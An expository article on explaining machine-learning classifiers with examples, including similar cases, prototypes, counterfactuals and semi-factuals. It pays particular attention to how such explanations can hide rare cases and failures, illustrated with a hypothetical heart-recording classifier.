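# Explaining machine-learning models with examples and past cases, and what such explanations miss about rare cases and failures

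## What it means to explain a model by examples

An example-based explanation explains a machine-learning model by showing one or more data points. Other kinds of explanation list the important features of an input, state rules or describe the model's behaviour in text. An example-based explanation might support a house-price estimate with the prices of a few comparable houses, or a medical prediction with the records of a few earlier patients. Researchers also use the term "case-based explanation", which fits best when the examples are similar past cases shown with their outcomes. These explanations are appealing partly because people such as doctors and estate agents already know how to read a case. However, a handful of examples is a very small sample of what a model does, and many methods of choosing them favour whatever is common in the data.

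### The parts of a classifier

Much of the work on example-based explanation concerns classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier might take an electrical recording of a patient's heart and output "normal" or the name of a disorder. Its developers assemble a training set of recordings that cardiologists have labeled, rather than writing the rules themselves. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until the outputs mostly agree with the labels.

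The program measures disagreement with a loss function, which gives a high value when the model's output for a training example is far from the label and a low value when it is close. In the notation of Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of the field, a training example $z_j$ pairs an input with its label, $\theta$ stands for the parameters, and training seeks the parameters that minimise the average loss $\mathcal{L}$ over all $n$ examples:

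$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} l(z_j, \theta)$$

Every training example counts equally toward the average loss. If one kind of input makes up one percent of the training set, it supplies one percent of the terms in that average, so a model can reach a low average loss while doing badly on every input of that kind.

A neural network, the type of model behind most current systems, passes its input through a series of layers. An embedding is the list of numbers that one of the later layers produces, and it serves as the model's internal representation of the input. The distance between two embeddings measures how similar the inputs are for the model, which can differ from how similar they look to a person. Poché and colleagues note that someone who sees two red, round objects may suppose that the colour makes them similar while the model relies on the shape. The decision boundary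 is the set of inputs at which the prediction changes from one class to another. A small change to an input can flip the prediction if the input is close to this boundary, but not if it is far away.

### From case-based reasoning to twin systems

Explaining by cases is older than the models it is now used to explain. It comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence with roots in Roger Schank's work on memory and reminding in the early 1980s. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994), an overview that later authors still cite for its definitions, gives the example of a physician whose patient reminds him of one he treated two weeks earlier. If the important symptoms match, he starts from the earlier diagnosis and treatment. In the overview's four-step process, a case-based system retrieves the most similar stored cases, reuses their solution for the new problem,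 revises that solution if a test shows it to be wrong, and retains whatever may be useful later. The system also stores failures and the reasons for them so that it can avoid repeating them. The first case-based system, Janet Kolodner's CYRUS at Yale University, answered questions about the travels and meetings of former US secretary of state Cyrus Vance.

A case in this tradition is a fairly rich record. Aamodt and Plaza would not count a list of feature values with a class attached as a typical case, and they expect a typical system to adapt an old solution to new circumstances. Example-based explanations of machine-learning models keep less of the original idea. Dodge (2022) argues against such explanations in *Position* and observes that they involve only retrieval and reuse. The "case" is also often just a training example of the kind Aamodt and Plaza consider atypical.

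For some models, showing examples is enough to explain a prediction. A k-nearest-neighbours classifier stores its training set, finds the k stored cases closest to the query (the input whose prediction needs explaining) and outputs the class that most of them share. Anyone who sees those k cases and knows the distance measure can see how the classifier made its prediction. An ordinary neural network does not look up training cases when it makes a prediction, so explaining it with cases requires a separate method for choosing them.

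Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, describe one way to explain a model by examples, which they call a twin system. A neural network and a case-retrieval system run as separate modules over the same dataset. The network makes the predictions, and the retrieval system explains them by finding similar cases. To judge similarity, it uses a description of what the network has learned, typically the importance of each feature to the network's predictions. In their illustration, a network predicts the price of a house from features such as its size, location and number of rooms. Its twin finds houses that resemble the query on the features that matter to the prediction and shows the reader their prices.

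The definition excludes systems in which the network only prepares features for a case-based predictor, and systems in which both modules make predictions. Keane and Kenny read 90 of 1,102 search results in full and found 34 papers that described true twins, covering 21 distinct systems. The earliest appeared in 1999, when two groups arrived at the idea separately. A group in South Korea took feature weights from the network. In *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999) used the trained model itself as the measure of distance between patients.

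A twin can help explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. Keane and Kenny show a network that classifies a handwritten 6 as a 0. The nearest training images look like 6s but are labelled 0, which suggests that faulty training data caused the error. Keane and Kenny also say that a twin works only if the network is reasonably accurate, the extracted weights are faithful to what it computes, the neighbours relate to the query in a fairly simple way, and the reader knows the domain well enough to see that relation. Faithfulness is the hardest of these for the reader to check, because plausible neighbours will appear whether or not the weights are faithful.

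Dodge's main objection is a conjecture that case-based explanation is a bad idea for any model that does not itself work by nearest neighbours or something similar, because it suggests a procedure that the model does not follow. The mismatch was visible in an earlier experiment, in which Dodge and colleagues explained a model's predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. The explanations reported how many people with identical features in the training data had reoffended. For 16 percent of the test data, fewer than half of those people shared the predicted outcome, so the explanation contradicted the prediction it was supposed to support.

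Leake (2022), in *Case-Based Explanation*, answers that the form of explanation should depend on its purpose. A person who wants assurance about a single answer can get it from similar cases, even if they were selected without regard to how the model works, as long as similar problems in that domain really do have similar outcomes. House prices come close to meeting this condition, but car accidents do not because chance plays a large part in them, so a driver has good reason to be unimpressed when an insurer cites the accident of another driver with a similar record. A person who wants to know whether to trust the model needs cases whose selection reflects the model's own reasoning. Leake's position seems more useful than Dodge's, though it is consistent with much of Dodge's argument, since similar cases selected without regard to the model's reasoning provide evidence about the domain but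 very little about the model.

Other developers avoid the mismatch by building the comparison into the model. In *Prototype Language Models* (2026), training keeps a language model's prototypes close to recurring groups of training examples, and each prototype adds directly to the scores the model uses to pick the next piece of text.

### The kinds of example

Similar past cases are only one kind of example. The main kinds are used to answer different questions. Some describe a single prediction, some the whole model, and some only the data.

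| Kind of example | Question it addresses | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Similar case | Which known cases are most like this one? | One prediction |
| Contrast case | What would change the prediction, and what would leave it the same? | One prediction and the decision boundary near it |
| Prototype | What is typical of this class or dataset? | Often only the data; the whole model if the model plays a part in the choice |
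| Criticism | Which real cases do the prototypes represent badly? | The same as the prototypes it accompanies |
| Influential training example | Which training examples, if removed or given more weight, would change the output? | One prediction or the whole model |

Similar cases and contrast cases both start from the query. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining models to people without technical training, distinguishes them by their predictions. Both share features with the query, but a counterfactual example must have a different prediction, while a similar example may have the same prediction or a different one. A reader who expects similar cases to support a prediction will be confused by a close neighbour that the model puts in another class, and Poché and colleagues treat this as a major weakness of methods that ignore the decision boundary. Contrast cases take the boundary into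 account. The counterfactual is the nearest case on the other side, and the semi-factual is a case that differs greatly from the query but still gets the same prediction. People express semi-factuals with "even if", as in "the model would have called this heart recording abnormal even if the patient's pulse had been much slower".

Prototypes are easier to misread. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) paraphrases a prototype explanation as "you were classified like these cases", which sounds like a statement about the model. Yet Poché and colleagues report that most methods select prototypes without using the model. With these methods, two classifiers trained on the same data would receive the same prototypes even if they disagreed on hundreds of recordings. Such prototypes summarise the data, but they become informative about a model once someone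 examines its predictions on them, or if they are selected in the model's embedding.

Influential training examples differ from all of these because calling them influential is a causal claim that the prediction would have been different had the training set been different. An example can also count against a prediction. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a training image that the model represents as similar to the query but that has a different label. Similarity and influence are easy to confuse because methods for finding either produce a short list of training examples. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents a method that retrieves the training data a language model represents as similar to its output, but explicitly does not claim that those data influenced the output.

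### Rare cases, failures and unfamiliar inputs

Suppose a training set holds 1,000 heart recordings of a single disorder, which all belong to the same class. Of these, 990 show the disorder in its common form and 10 show it in a rare form that looks different on the trace.

A recording of the rare form is a rare case however the model classifies it. A failure is a wrong or unwanted output, and it can occur on any sort of input. A model might classify all ten rare recordings correctly because the rare form has a distinctive shape, but get 100 of the common ones wrong because a loose electrode added noise. Another model might get all 990 common recordings right and all ten rare ones wrong. It would be 99 percent accurate on the class but wrong for every patient with the rare form.

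An unfamiliar input is one unlike anything in the training set, such as a recording from a new type of sensor or a third form of the disorder that none of the 1,000 patients had. The model may still classify it correctly, but the training set contains no real precedent that could explain the prediction. A good retrieval method can find the ten precedents for a query of the rare form, but it will return the nearest neighbours of an unfamiliar query too. Poché and colleagues warn that where training data are sparse, the retrieved cases may be so far from the query that their relevance is doubtful.

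The literature does not always distinguish between these. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016), which introduced a widely cited method for finding criticisms, defines them as examples that show what the prototypes fail to capture. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) describes prototypes as instances that the model predicts well and criticisms as those it predicts badly. The two definitions can pick out entirely different recordings. If the prototypes came only from the common form, the ten rare recordings would be natural criticisms in Kim and colleagues' sense, even if the model classified all ten correctly. For that same model, the criticisms in the health-care survey's sense would be the 100 noisy recordings of the common form. A cardiologist who receives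 a page of "criticisms" needs to know which definition was used before drawing conclusions about the model's weak points.

The same problem arises when the rare cases are a group of people. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) points out that prototypes drawn mainly from a majority group may be uninformative for members of a minority.

A small set of examples can leave out a rare kind of case. If someone picks five of the 1,000 recordings at random, the chance that none shows the rare form is about 95 percent. With 25 recordings, the largest explanation that *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) evaluates, the chance is still about 78 percent, and a method that looks for typical cases may well leave the rare form out. A cardiologist who sees 25 common recordings, all correctly classified, has some evidence about how the model handles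 the common form, but the model could still recognise the rare form every time or always miss it.

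## Retrieving similar past cases for one prediction

To explain a single prediction with similar cases, a developer first chooses which stored cases to search, then decides how to describe each case in numbers and how to measure the distance between two descriptions. A search returns the k nearest neighbours of the query. The developer should check what the model predicts for each neighbour before anyone sees them.

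Similar cases are usually retrieved from the training set. In an explanation for a cardiologist, it would be a mistake to remove the training cases that the model misclassifies, even though they can make the neighbours look inconsistent. If the model gets all ten recordings of the rare heart disorder wrong, this would remove every example of the disorder. Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, removed misclassified cases to get a clean comparison of retrieval methods, and found that leaving them in lowered the scores without appreciably changing the ranking of the methods.

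The final check is needed because each neighbour has a label from a person and a prediction from the model. If both match the prediction for the query, the neighbour is a precedent for that prediction. If only the neighbour's prediction matches, the model has already made a mistake on a similar recording, which is a reason to doubt the new prediction. If the model predicts another class for the neighbour, the decision boundary runs between the two recordings, and the neighbour is more like a contrast case.

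### What each distance measures

The simplest distance compares the inputs directly. If $x$ is the query and $x'$ a stored case, both written as lists of numbers, the Euclidean distance is

$$d_{\text{input}}(x,x') = \lVert x-x'\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)^2}$$

This formula does not use the model, so we can learn nothing from the neighbours about how the model works. The distance can also measure similarity poorly. Two identical heartbeats may be a large distance apart when compared point by point if one starts a fraction of a second later.

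A second option is to compare embeddings. With $h(x)$ for the output of the last hidden layer, the one just before the class scores, the distance becomes

$$d_{\text{hidden}}(x,x') = \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert_2$$

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, used training images that were close to the input in the model's internal representations to investigate a known error. An image classifier had labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The ten nearest training images from that class showed basketball players, often with a ball in the air near the top of the picture, which suggested that the ball mattered to the prediction. To test this, Papernot and McDaniel cropped the ball out, and the prediction changed to "racket".

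Distance between embeddings gives every number in the embedding equal weight, including those that barely affect the predicted class. Kenny and Keane's method, COLE (Contributions Oriented Local Explanations), compares feature-attribution maps instead. Such a map divides a prediction into the amounts that each feature contributed. Where the last hidden layer feeds directly into the class scores, the contribution of feature $i$ is its value multiplied by the weight $w_{i,\hat{y}(x)}$ that connects it to the predicted class $\hat{y}(x)$:

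$$c_i(x) = h_i(x)\,w_{i,\hat{y}(x)}, \qquad d_{\text{COLE}}(x,x') = \lVert c(x)-c(x')\rVert_2$$

Suppose an embedding has two features, with weights of 3 and 0.1 for the predicted class, and the query has the values (2, 5). Case A has the values (2, 1) and case B has (1, 5), and the model puts both in the same class as the query. B is closer by embedding distance, at 1 compared with 4 for A. Multiplying each value by its weight gives contributions of (6, 0.5) for the query, (6, 0.1) for A and (3, 0.5) for B. A is closer by COLE, which measures the distance between contributions, at 0.4 compared with 3 for B, because A matches the query on the feature that produced nearly all of the score.

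In this simple arrangement, the contributions add up exactly to the class score, apart from a constant. When there are further layers in between, COLE has to estimate the contributions with an attribution method such as DeepLIFT, which traces the output back through the network. Poché and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned whether attribution methods capture what a network does internally, and that doubt also applies to COLE.

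Kenny and Keane tested the method by letting the nearest neighbours classify each test input and counting how often they agreed with the network. Over five tests on image data, mean agreement was 0.849 with plain embeddings and 0.996 with COLE. The gap was widest for a large network trained on other images, where agreement rose from 0.705 to 0.984. Preparing the contributions for 60,000 small photographs took just under two hours on a laptop. Each search then took less than 0.05 seconds, excluding the time to compute the query's own contributions.

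High agreement partly follows from COLE's design, because it computes each case's contributions for the class that the network predicts. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, describe the effect as finding neighbours that the network puts in the same class as the query for similar reasons. In their example, the network mistakes a handwritten 6 for a 1, and the explanation is an image of a 1. The image shows what the network confused the 6 with, but a reader who did not know the correct answer could take it as support for the prediction. *NObSP* (2026) presents a method that also retrieves cases by their contributions to the predicted class, comparing the directions of the contribution vectors.

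### Minimum tests for a similarity measure

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared 14 measures, not including COLE, on six datasets of images, text and tables. They set three tests that any measure should pass:

- **Random model.** They ranked the training examples by similarity to a query, first with the trained model and then with one whose parameters were random. If the two rankings are much alike, the measure largely ignores the model.
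- **Same class.** The nearest training example should belong to the class that the model predicts for the query.
- **Same subclass.** They merged each dataset's original classes at random into two large ones and trained a model to tell those two apart. The nearest example should still come from the query's original class, so that a picture of a cat does not get a frog as its explanation merely because both fell into the same large class.

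The table gives the results for some of the measures. The last two columns show the average share of queries that passed.

| Measure | Random model | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance between inputs | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
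| Dot product, last hidden layer | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Cosine of loss gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The cosine compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The dot product also depends on length, and it scored poorly because a few training examples with very long vectors came out as "most similar" to queries of every class.

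The best measure, gradient cosine, uses the gradient of the loss, which lists how a small change in each parameter would change the loss on one example. Two examples have similar gradients if training on them would push the parameters in the same direction. For logistic regression, a classifier with no hidden layers, Hanawa and colleagues show that gradient cosine splits into two factors:

$$\cos(g,g') = \cos(r,r')\,\cos(x,x')$$

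Here $g$ is the gradient, and $r$ is the list of predicted class probabilities minus the label, which is written as 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. If two examples have the same label, the first factor cannot be negative. With two classes, it is exactly 1 for equal labels and −1 for different ones, so the measure strongly favours training examples that share the query's label. A new query has no label, so Hanawa and colleagues use the predicted class instead. The score of 0.996 therefore means that the neighbours' labels nearly always match the model's prediction, which they would also do when the prediction is wrong.

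The subclass test is more relevant to rare cases, since a rare form of a disorder is a subclass that the labels do not record. Even gradient cosine picked an example from the wrong subclass for about a quarter of the queries, and Euclidean distance in the last hidden layer did so for more than a third. The model had classified these queries correctly, and the subclasses were ordinary classes from standard datasets. Retrieval would probably make more errors for a form with only ten examples.

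### Three ways retrieval fails on rare cases

Suppose the heart model's training set contains 9,000 normal recordings as well as the 1,000 recordings of the disorder, 990 in the common form and 10 in the rare one, and that the model has learned to recognise the rare form and gives it its own region in the embedding. A new patient with the rare form then has at most ten real precedents. The three nearest neighbours may all be real precedents, but at least 40 of the nearest 50 must be recordings of something else. If the patient has an unfamiliar form, none of the neighbours is a real precedent. A screen that only lists neighbours in order of rank does not show how many of them are real precedents.

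Showing the distance beside each neighbour seems an obvious remedy, but in high dimensions distance says surprisingly little about how rare a case is. Let $n$ be the number of stored cases, $p$ their density around the query and $d$ the number of dimensions. A ball of radius $r$ has volume $V_d r^d$, where $V_d$ is a constant, so it should contain about $n\,p\,V_d\,r^d$ cases if the density is roughly even inside it. Setting that number to $k$ gives the distance to the k-th neighbour:

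$$r_k \approx \left(\frac{k}{n\,p\,V_d}\right)^{1/d} \propto p^{-1/d}$$

If one region is 1,000 times sparser than another, its points are ten times as far from their neighbours in three dimensions, but only about twice as far ($1000^{1/10}$) in ten dimensions and 1.15 times as far in 50. If the two forms of the disorder filled regions of equal size in ten dimensions, the rare form's region would be 99 times sparser, but neighbours there would be only about 1.6 times as far away. Ordinary variation between patients could easily hide a difference of that size.

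The relevant $d$ is the effective, or intrinsic, dimension, which is the number of directions in which embeddings vary. *Pre-processing and Compression* (2024) describes how networks map images to representations of much lower dimension than the images, and estimates that dimension from the representations. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) finds that common estimators are heavily biased in high dimensions and do not track the true dimension of a network's layers, so a dimension of ten is only illustrative. Rare cases do not always lie in sparse regions, because ten nearly identical recordings can form a small, dense cluster.

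The most serious failure occurs when the model has not learned to separate the rare form at all. The ten rare recordings barely affect the average loss, so training does little to make the model learn what distinguishes them. Suppose the rare form looks like a normal trace except for a small notch, and the embedding does not encode the notch. For a patient with the rare form, the model predicts "normal" and the embedding falls among those of the 9,000 normal recordings.

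The cardiologist asks for three neighbours and sees three traces that are close to the query, labelled "normal", and correctly classified by the model. The explanation looks excellent, but the patient has the disorder. The ten rare training recordings could expose the mistake, but they are scattered among the normal ones. If they are scattered evenly, the chance that none of them appears among the three neighbours is about 99.7 percent. With 75 neighbours, it is still about 92 percent.

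A more sophisticated measure may not help. COLE can only reweight features that the network has already computed, and the notch is not one of them. Gradient cosine could make retrieval worse. It uses the predicted label "normal" for the query, while the ten rare recordings are labelled "disorder", so in the two-class logistic case the first factor is −1 and a rare recording ranks lower the better it matches the query.

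Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show the same mechanism in an experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' embeddings overlapped heavily with the cats' because training had not required features that separate the two. A detector that used distance from the training classes scored 0.537 at telling dogs from the known classes, where 0.5 is chance. Dogs were absent from the training set, whereas the rare heart recordings are present in small numbers, but a network can fail to learn the distinguishing feature in either case.

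### Scoring how well the neighbours support a prediction

The main reply to these problems is to measure how well the stored cases support each prediction, and to abstain when the support is weak. The best-known method is Papernot and McDaniel's deep k-nearest neighbours. It searches for neighbours at every layer of the network, because a network that ends up with the wrong class must have moved the input towards that class at some point, and the earlier layers may still place it among cases of the right one. It works as follows:

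1. Run every training example through the trained network and store the output of each layer.
2. Run the query through the network. At each layer $\lambda$, find the k training examples with the closest outputs and collect their labels in a list $\Omega_\lambda$.
3. For each candidate class $j$, count the neighbours across all $l$ layers whose label is not $j$. This count is the nonconformity:

$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} \bigl|\{\,i\in\Omega_\lambda : i\neq j\,\}\bigr|$$

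4. Compute the same count for a separate calibration set of labelled cases, using each case's true label. Call the resulting set of counts $A$.
5. For each class, find the share of calibration cases that had at least as many dissenting neighbours as the query has:

$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha\in A : \alpha\geq\alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}$$

6. Predict the class with the largest $p_j(x)$. That largest value is the credibility of the prediction.

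For example, a network might have four layers with 75 neighbours at each, 300 in all, and a calibration set of 750 recordings. For one query, 285 neighbours have the label "normal" and 15 have other labels. If 600 of the calibration recordings had at least 15 neighbours with labels different from their own, the credibility of "normal" is 0.8. For another query, 120 neighbours have labels different from the predicted one, and only 15 calibration recordings had at least that many. The prediction's credibility is 0.02, and a cautious system would pass the recording to a cardiologist. Credibility compares a query with ordinary cases, so a value of 0.8 does not mean an 80 percent chance that the prediction is right.

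Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers and traffic signs, with 75 neighbours per layer. Its accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original networks' accuracy. The more important test used inputs unlike the training data, for which a good score should be low. On pictures of letters, the digit network's own output probability averaged 33 percent, while credibility averaged 6 percent. On photographs of animals and objects, the house-number network's averages were 52 and 15 percent. Papernot and McDaniel also found test images with wrong or ambiguous labels by looking for predictions that had high credibility but contradicted the label.

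Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, applied the method to six text-classification tasks, again with almost no change in accuracy. They used a simpler score, the share of neighbours in the predicted class. They describe labelling the stored examples with the model's predictions, whereas Papernot and McDaniel use the training labels. The difference could matter a great deal for a rare form. If the model misclassifies the ten rare recordings as normal, they count against a prediction of "normal" under the training labels but in favour of it under the model's own.

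Credibility is also unreliable when the rare form is this scarce. With 75 neighbours per layer, at least 65 must come from outside the rare form even if the network separates it perfectly. If those 65 are mostly normal recordings, a correct prediction of the disorder will get low credibility, so the number of neighbours (k) should be smaller than the smallest group that matters. Calibration does not correct for this, because 750 recordings drawn from the same population would contain on average less than one of the rare form. If the rare form is mixed in with normal recordings at every layer, nearly all of the neighbours will be labelled normal, and a wrong prediction of normal will get high credibility.

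### Abstaining when the neighbours are far away

Credibility depends on the neighbours' labels and ignores their distances, so an input far from every training example can still score well if its neighbours share a label. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use distance alone. They scale every embedding to length one, measure the distance from the query to its k-th nearest training example, and reject the query if this distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold is typically set to accept 95 percent of ordinary data, so setting it requires no unfamiliar inputs.

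This rule wrongly accepted 29 percent of unfamiliar images, averaged over five datasets, when the network was trained in the standard way on small photographs of ten kinds of object. A rule based on distance to the centre of each class accepted 38 percent. The nearest-neighbour rule's figure fell to 11 percent with a training method that pulls examples of the same class together in the embedding, but it was 39 percent for photographs from a closely related dataset. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also reports that distance-based methods easily detect inputs from a different domain but do less well on those that resemble the training data. The rule may also reject a disproportionate share of rare cases. It can reject 500 of the 10,000 heart recordings and still meet its target, and those 500 could include all ten recordings of the rare form,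 even if the model classifies all ten correctly.

Li and colleagues argue that better thresholds cannot fix such methods, because distance in a classifier's embedding shows whether the network has produced unusual features, while the user wants to know whether the input is of an unfamiliar kind. They trained a separate classifier on the embeddings of both known and unfamiliar images, which gave it information no real detector would have, and it still could not fully separate the harder datasets. Keeping only the most useful dimensions of the embedding improved detection by more than ten percentage points on average, but those dimensions differed between kinds of unfamiliar images, so choosing them would require knowing in advance what to look for. Larger models and more data did not remove the problem.

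Their argument seems right about inputs that the embedding fails to distinguish, but abstaining can still be useful when the embedding separates an odd input from the rest. Distance and label agreement take little computation and catch different errors, so it makes sense to report both.

Some recent work also uses the neighbours to make the prediction. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, feed a network's embedding to a k-nearest-neighbours classifier and report that a few training examples can then account for each prediction with no loss of accuracy. This answers Dodge's objection that the cases play no part in the model's procedure, because the displayed neighbours now determine the output. But the classifier searches the same embedding, so it does not help the patient whose rare form sits among the normal recordings.

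For the heart model, the display should therefore show each neighbour's label, the model's prediction for it, and how its distance from the patient's recording compares with the distances typical of held-out recordings. It should also be able to retrieve training cases that the model misclassified. If the hospital knows which ten recordings show the rare form, someone should also test the model on them, preferably along with new recordings of the same form, since the model may have memorised the ten. If the model classifies most of these recordings as normal, a "normal" prediction is weak evidence that a patient doesn't have the rare form, even when the neighbours are close and all labelled normal.

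## Adding contrast cases near the decision boundary

Contrast cases help to locate the decision boundary. Similar cases show how a model treated inputs like the query, but not how far the query would have to change before the prediction changed. Suppose the heart model classifies a recording as normal and its three nearest neighbours are also normal. The cardiologist would see the same three traces whether the boundary lay just beyond those neighbours or a long way off.

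### Two searches over the training set

Poché and colleagues define both kinds of contrast case as optimisation problems. Let $\hat{y}(x)$ be the class that the model predicts for the query $x$, $X$ the set of training inputs, and $d$ a distance of the kind used to retrieve similar cases. The counterfactual is the nearest training case with a different prediction, and the semi-factual is the farthest one with the same prediction:

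$$\text{CF}(x) = \underset{x'\in X,\ \hat{y}(x')\neq\hat{y}(x)}{\arg\min}\ d(x,x'), \qquad \text{SF}(x) = \underset{x'\in X,\ \hat{y}(x')=\hat{y}(x)}{\arg\max}\ d(x,x')$$

Researchers also call this kind of counterfactual the nearest unlike neighbour. To find it, they sort the training cases by distance from the case being explained and stop at the first one that the model puts in another class.

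Semi-factuals have no universally accepted formal definition, as *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) notes. The formula above ignores direction, so the farthest case with the same prediction may be an extreme member of the class on the side away from the boundary. Poché and colleagues therefore add that a semi-factual should lie close to the boundary and in the direction of the nearest unlike neighbour. In *"Even if" Explanations*, Aryal and Keane (2023) compared five ways of choosing semi-factuals on seven datasets. The method designed to find the most distant cases did so, but it probably tended to pick outliers. In three of the datasets, every case it chose differed from the query in at least three features, which makes the comparison hard to follow.

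Counterfactuals and semi-factuals also affect people differently. Aryal and Keane describe an experiment by the psychologists Rachel McCloy and Ruth Byrne in which people read about a man who had an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. They judged his choice of dessert to be more of a cause if they read that he would have been fine with another dessert, and less of one if they read that he would have reacted to the banana split as well. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) gives an example from lending, in which a bank refuses someone a $70,000 loan and adds that it would also have refused $10,000. The amount is probably not the main reason for the refusal, but the applicant still has to guess what is.

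### A fortiori cases and near misses

Explaining a prediction with a case closer to the decision boundary predates the term "semi-factual" in this field. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, credit Dónal Doyle and colleagues with observing that a case between the query and the boundary is more convincing than the nearest neighbour. Such a case supports an a fortiori argument, one that applies with even greater force to the query. For example, if a hospital safely discharged a patient with a high temperature, that supports discharging a patient with a moderate temperature more strongly than another moderate case would.

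Doyle's method scored each stored case with functions that experts wrote by hand for every feature and class. An expert preferred the case selected this way to the nearest neighbour for eight of nine test queries. The exception was a query whose nearest neighbour was identical to it.

Cummins and Bridge (2006) removed the need for handwritten functions with *KLEOR*. The simplest version of their method finds the case of another class nearest to the query, called the nearest miss, and picks the case of the query's own class that is most similar to that miss. A stricter version also requires the chosen case to be closer to the query than the nearest miss is. Another version gives preference to cases with as many feature values as possible between those of the query and the nearest miss.

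Researchers tested these methods on records of 127 people who took a breathalyser test after drinking in Dublin pubs. Thirty staff and students then chose the more convincing explanation from each pair they were shown. The simplest version beat Doyle's method by 27 choices to 2, with one person undecided, but it had no suitable case for 20 percent of queries.

These results measure persuasion, but participants saw only correct predictions, so the experiment could not show whether an a fortiori case also makes people accept a wrong one. It seems likely to, since the method chooses a case for how well it supports whatever the model predicted. Cummins and Bridge also warn that cases near the boundary are more likely than others to contain errors in their values or labels, so a persuasive precedent may be mislabelled.

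Their method explained a nearest-neighbour classifier. To find cases that reflect a black-box model, Nugent and Cunningham make small changes to the query, record the model's output for each altered version, and fit a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients show which features matter near the query, and the system uses them as weights when it searches the real training cases. *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham and Nugent, 2009) describes a related method that uses logistic regression to give each nearby case a probability. The explanation is the case whose probability puts it closest to the local boundary. Aryal and Keane report that users were more satisfied with these explanations, and more confident in them, than with ordinary nearest neighbours.

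A near miss is a case that narrowly falls outside a class. Patrick Winston introduced the term in 1970 in work on teaching a computer concepts such as "arch". Two touching pillars under a roof are a near miss, because an arch needs a gap between its pillars. A tower of cubes is a far miss, and the computer learns much less from it. In *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (2021), Rabold, Siebers and Schmid use near misses to explain what a program has learned about family relations. To explain why Ian is Kate's grandfather, their method can contrast him with Jodie, who is not Kate's grandfather because she is female. The method can only select near misses from people already in the family tree.

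A near miss is informative because it differs so little from the query. Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham (2004) reason that if two similar cases have different outcomes, the features that do not match must account for the difference, unless the data are noisy. This reasoning identifies a single feature when only one differs, but when ten differ, it leaves ten candidates and all their combinations.

### A worked example with two features

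A hypothetical model uses the number of units drunk and the hours spent drinking to predict whether a drinker is over the legal limit. It predicts "over" whenever units minus hours is greater than 4. The query is someone who drank 8 units in 2 hours. For simplicity, one unit and one hour count as equal distances.

| Case | Units | Hours | Units minus hours | Prediction | Distance from query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
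| Query | 8 | 2 | 6 | Over | – |
| A | 8.5 | 2 | 6.5 | Over | 0.50 |
| B | 7 | 2.5 | 4.5 | Over | 1.12 |
| C | 6.5 | 3 | 3.5 | Under | 1.80 |
| D | 13 | 2 | 11 | Over | 5.00 |

A is the nearest neighbour, but it only weakly supports the prediction, because A drank more than the query and could be over the limit while the query was under it. B is the a fortiori case because B drank less than the query over a longer time and was still over. C is the nearest unlike neighbour. All three of Cummins and Bridge's versions would choose B, which is the closest "over" case to C and lies between C and the query on both features.

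The plain formula for a semi-factual returns D, which shows the drinker something nobody doubted, that they would have been over the limit even if they had drunk 13 units.

Together, B and C show that the prediction changes somewhere between 7 units in 2.5 hours and 6.5 units in 3 hours. The reader still has to guess the shape of the boundary. Here the boundary is straight, but Poché and colleagues point out that in a more complex model, the line from a semi-factual to a counterfactual may cross the boundary several times.

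### Real and generated contrast cases

C is a real case, so someone did drink that amount over that time, but a smaller change would also alter the prediction. A program that can invent cases could offer 7 units in 3 hours, at a distance of 1.41 instead of C's 1.80. The gap between the best real case and the best invented one grows where training data are thin, and it can become a serious problem there.

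Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, measured how often real cases make good counterfactuals. They call a counterfactual good if it differs from the query in no more than two features. In their example, an 80 kg man drinks six units in an hour on an empty stomach and is over the limit. A good counterfactual is the same man drinking the same amount in an hour and a half and staying under the limit. A bad one is a woman of the same weight who had a full meal and drank 6.5 units in three hours. She is also under the limit, but the reader cannot tell which of the four differences mattered.

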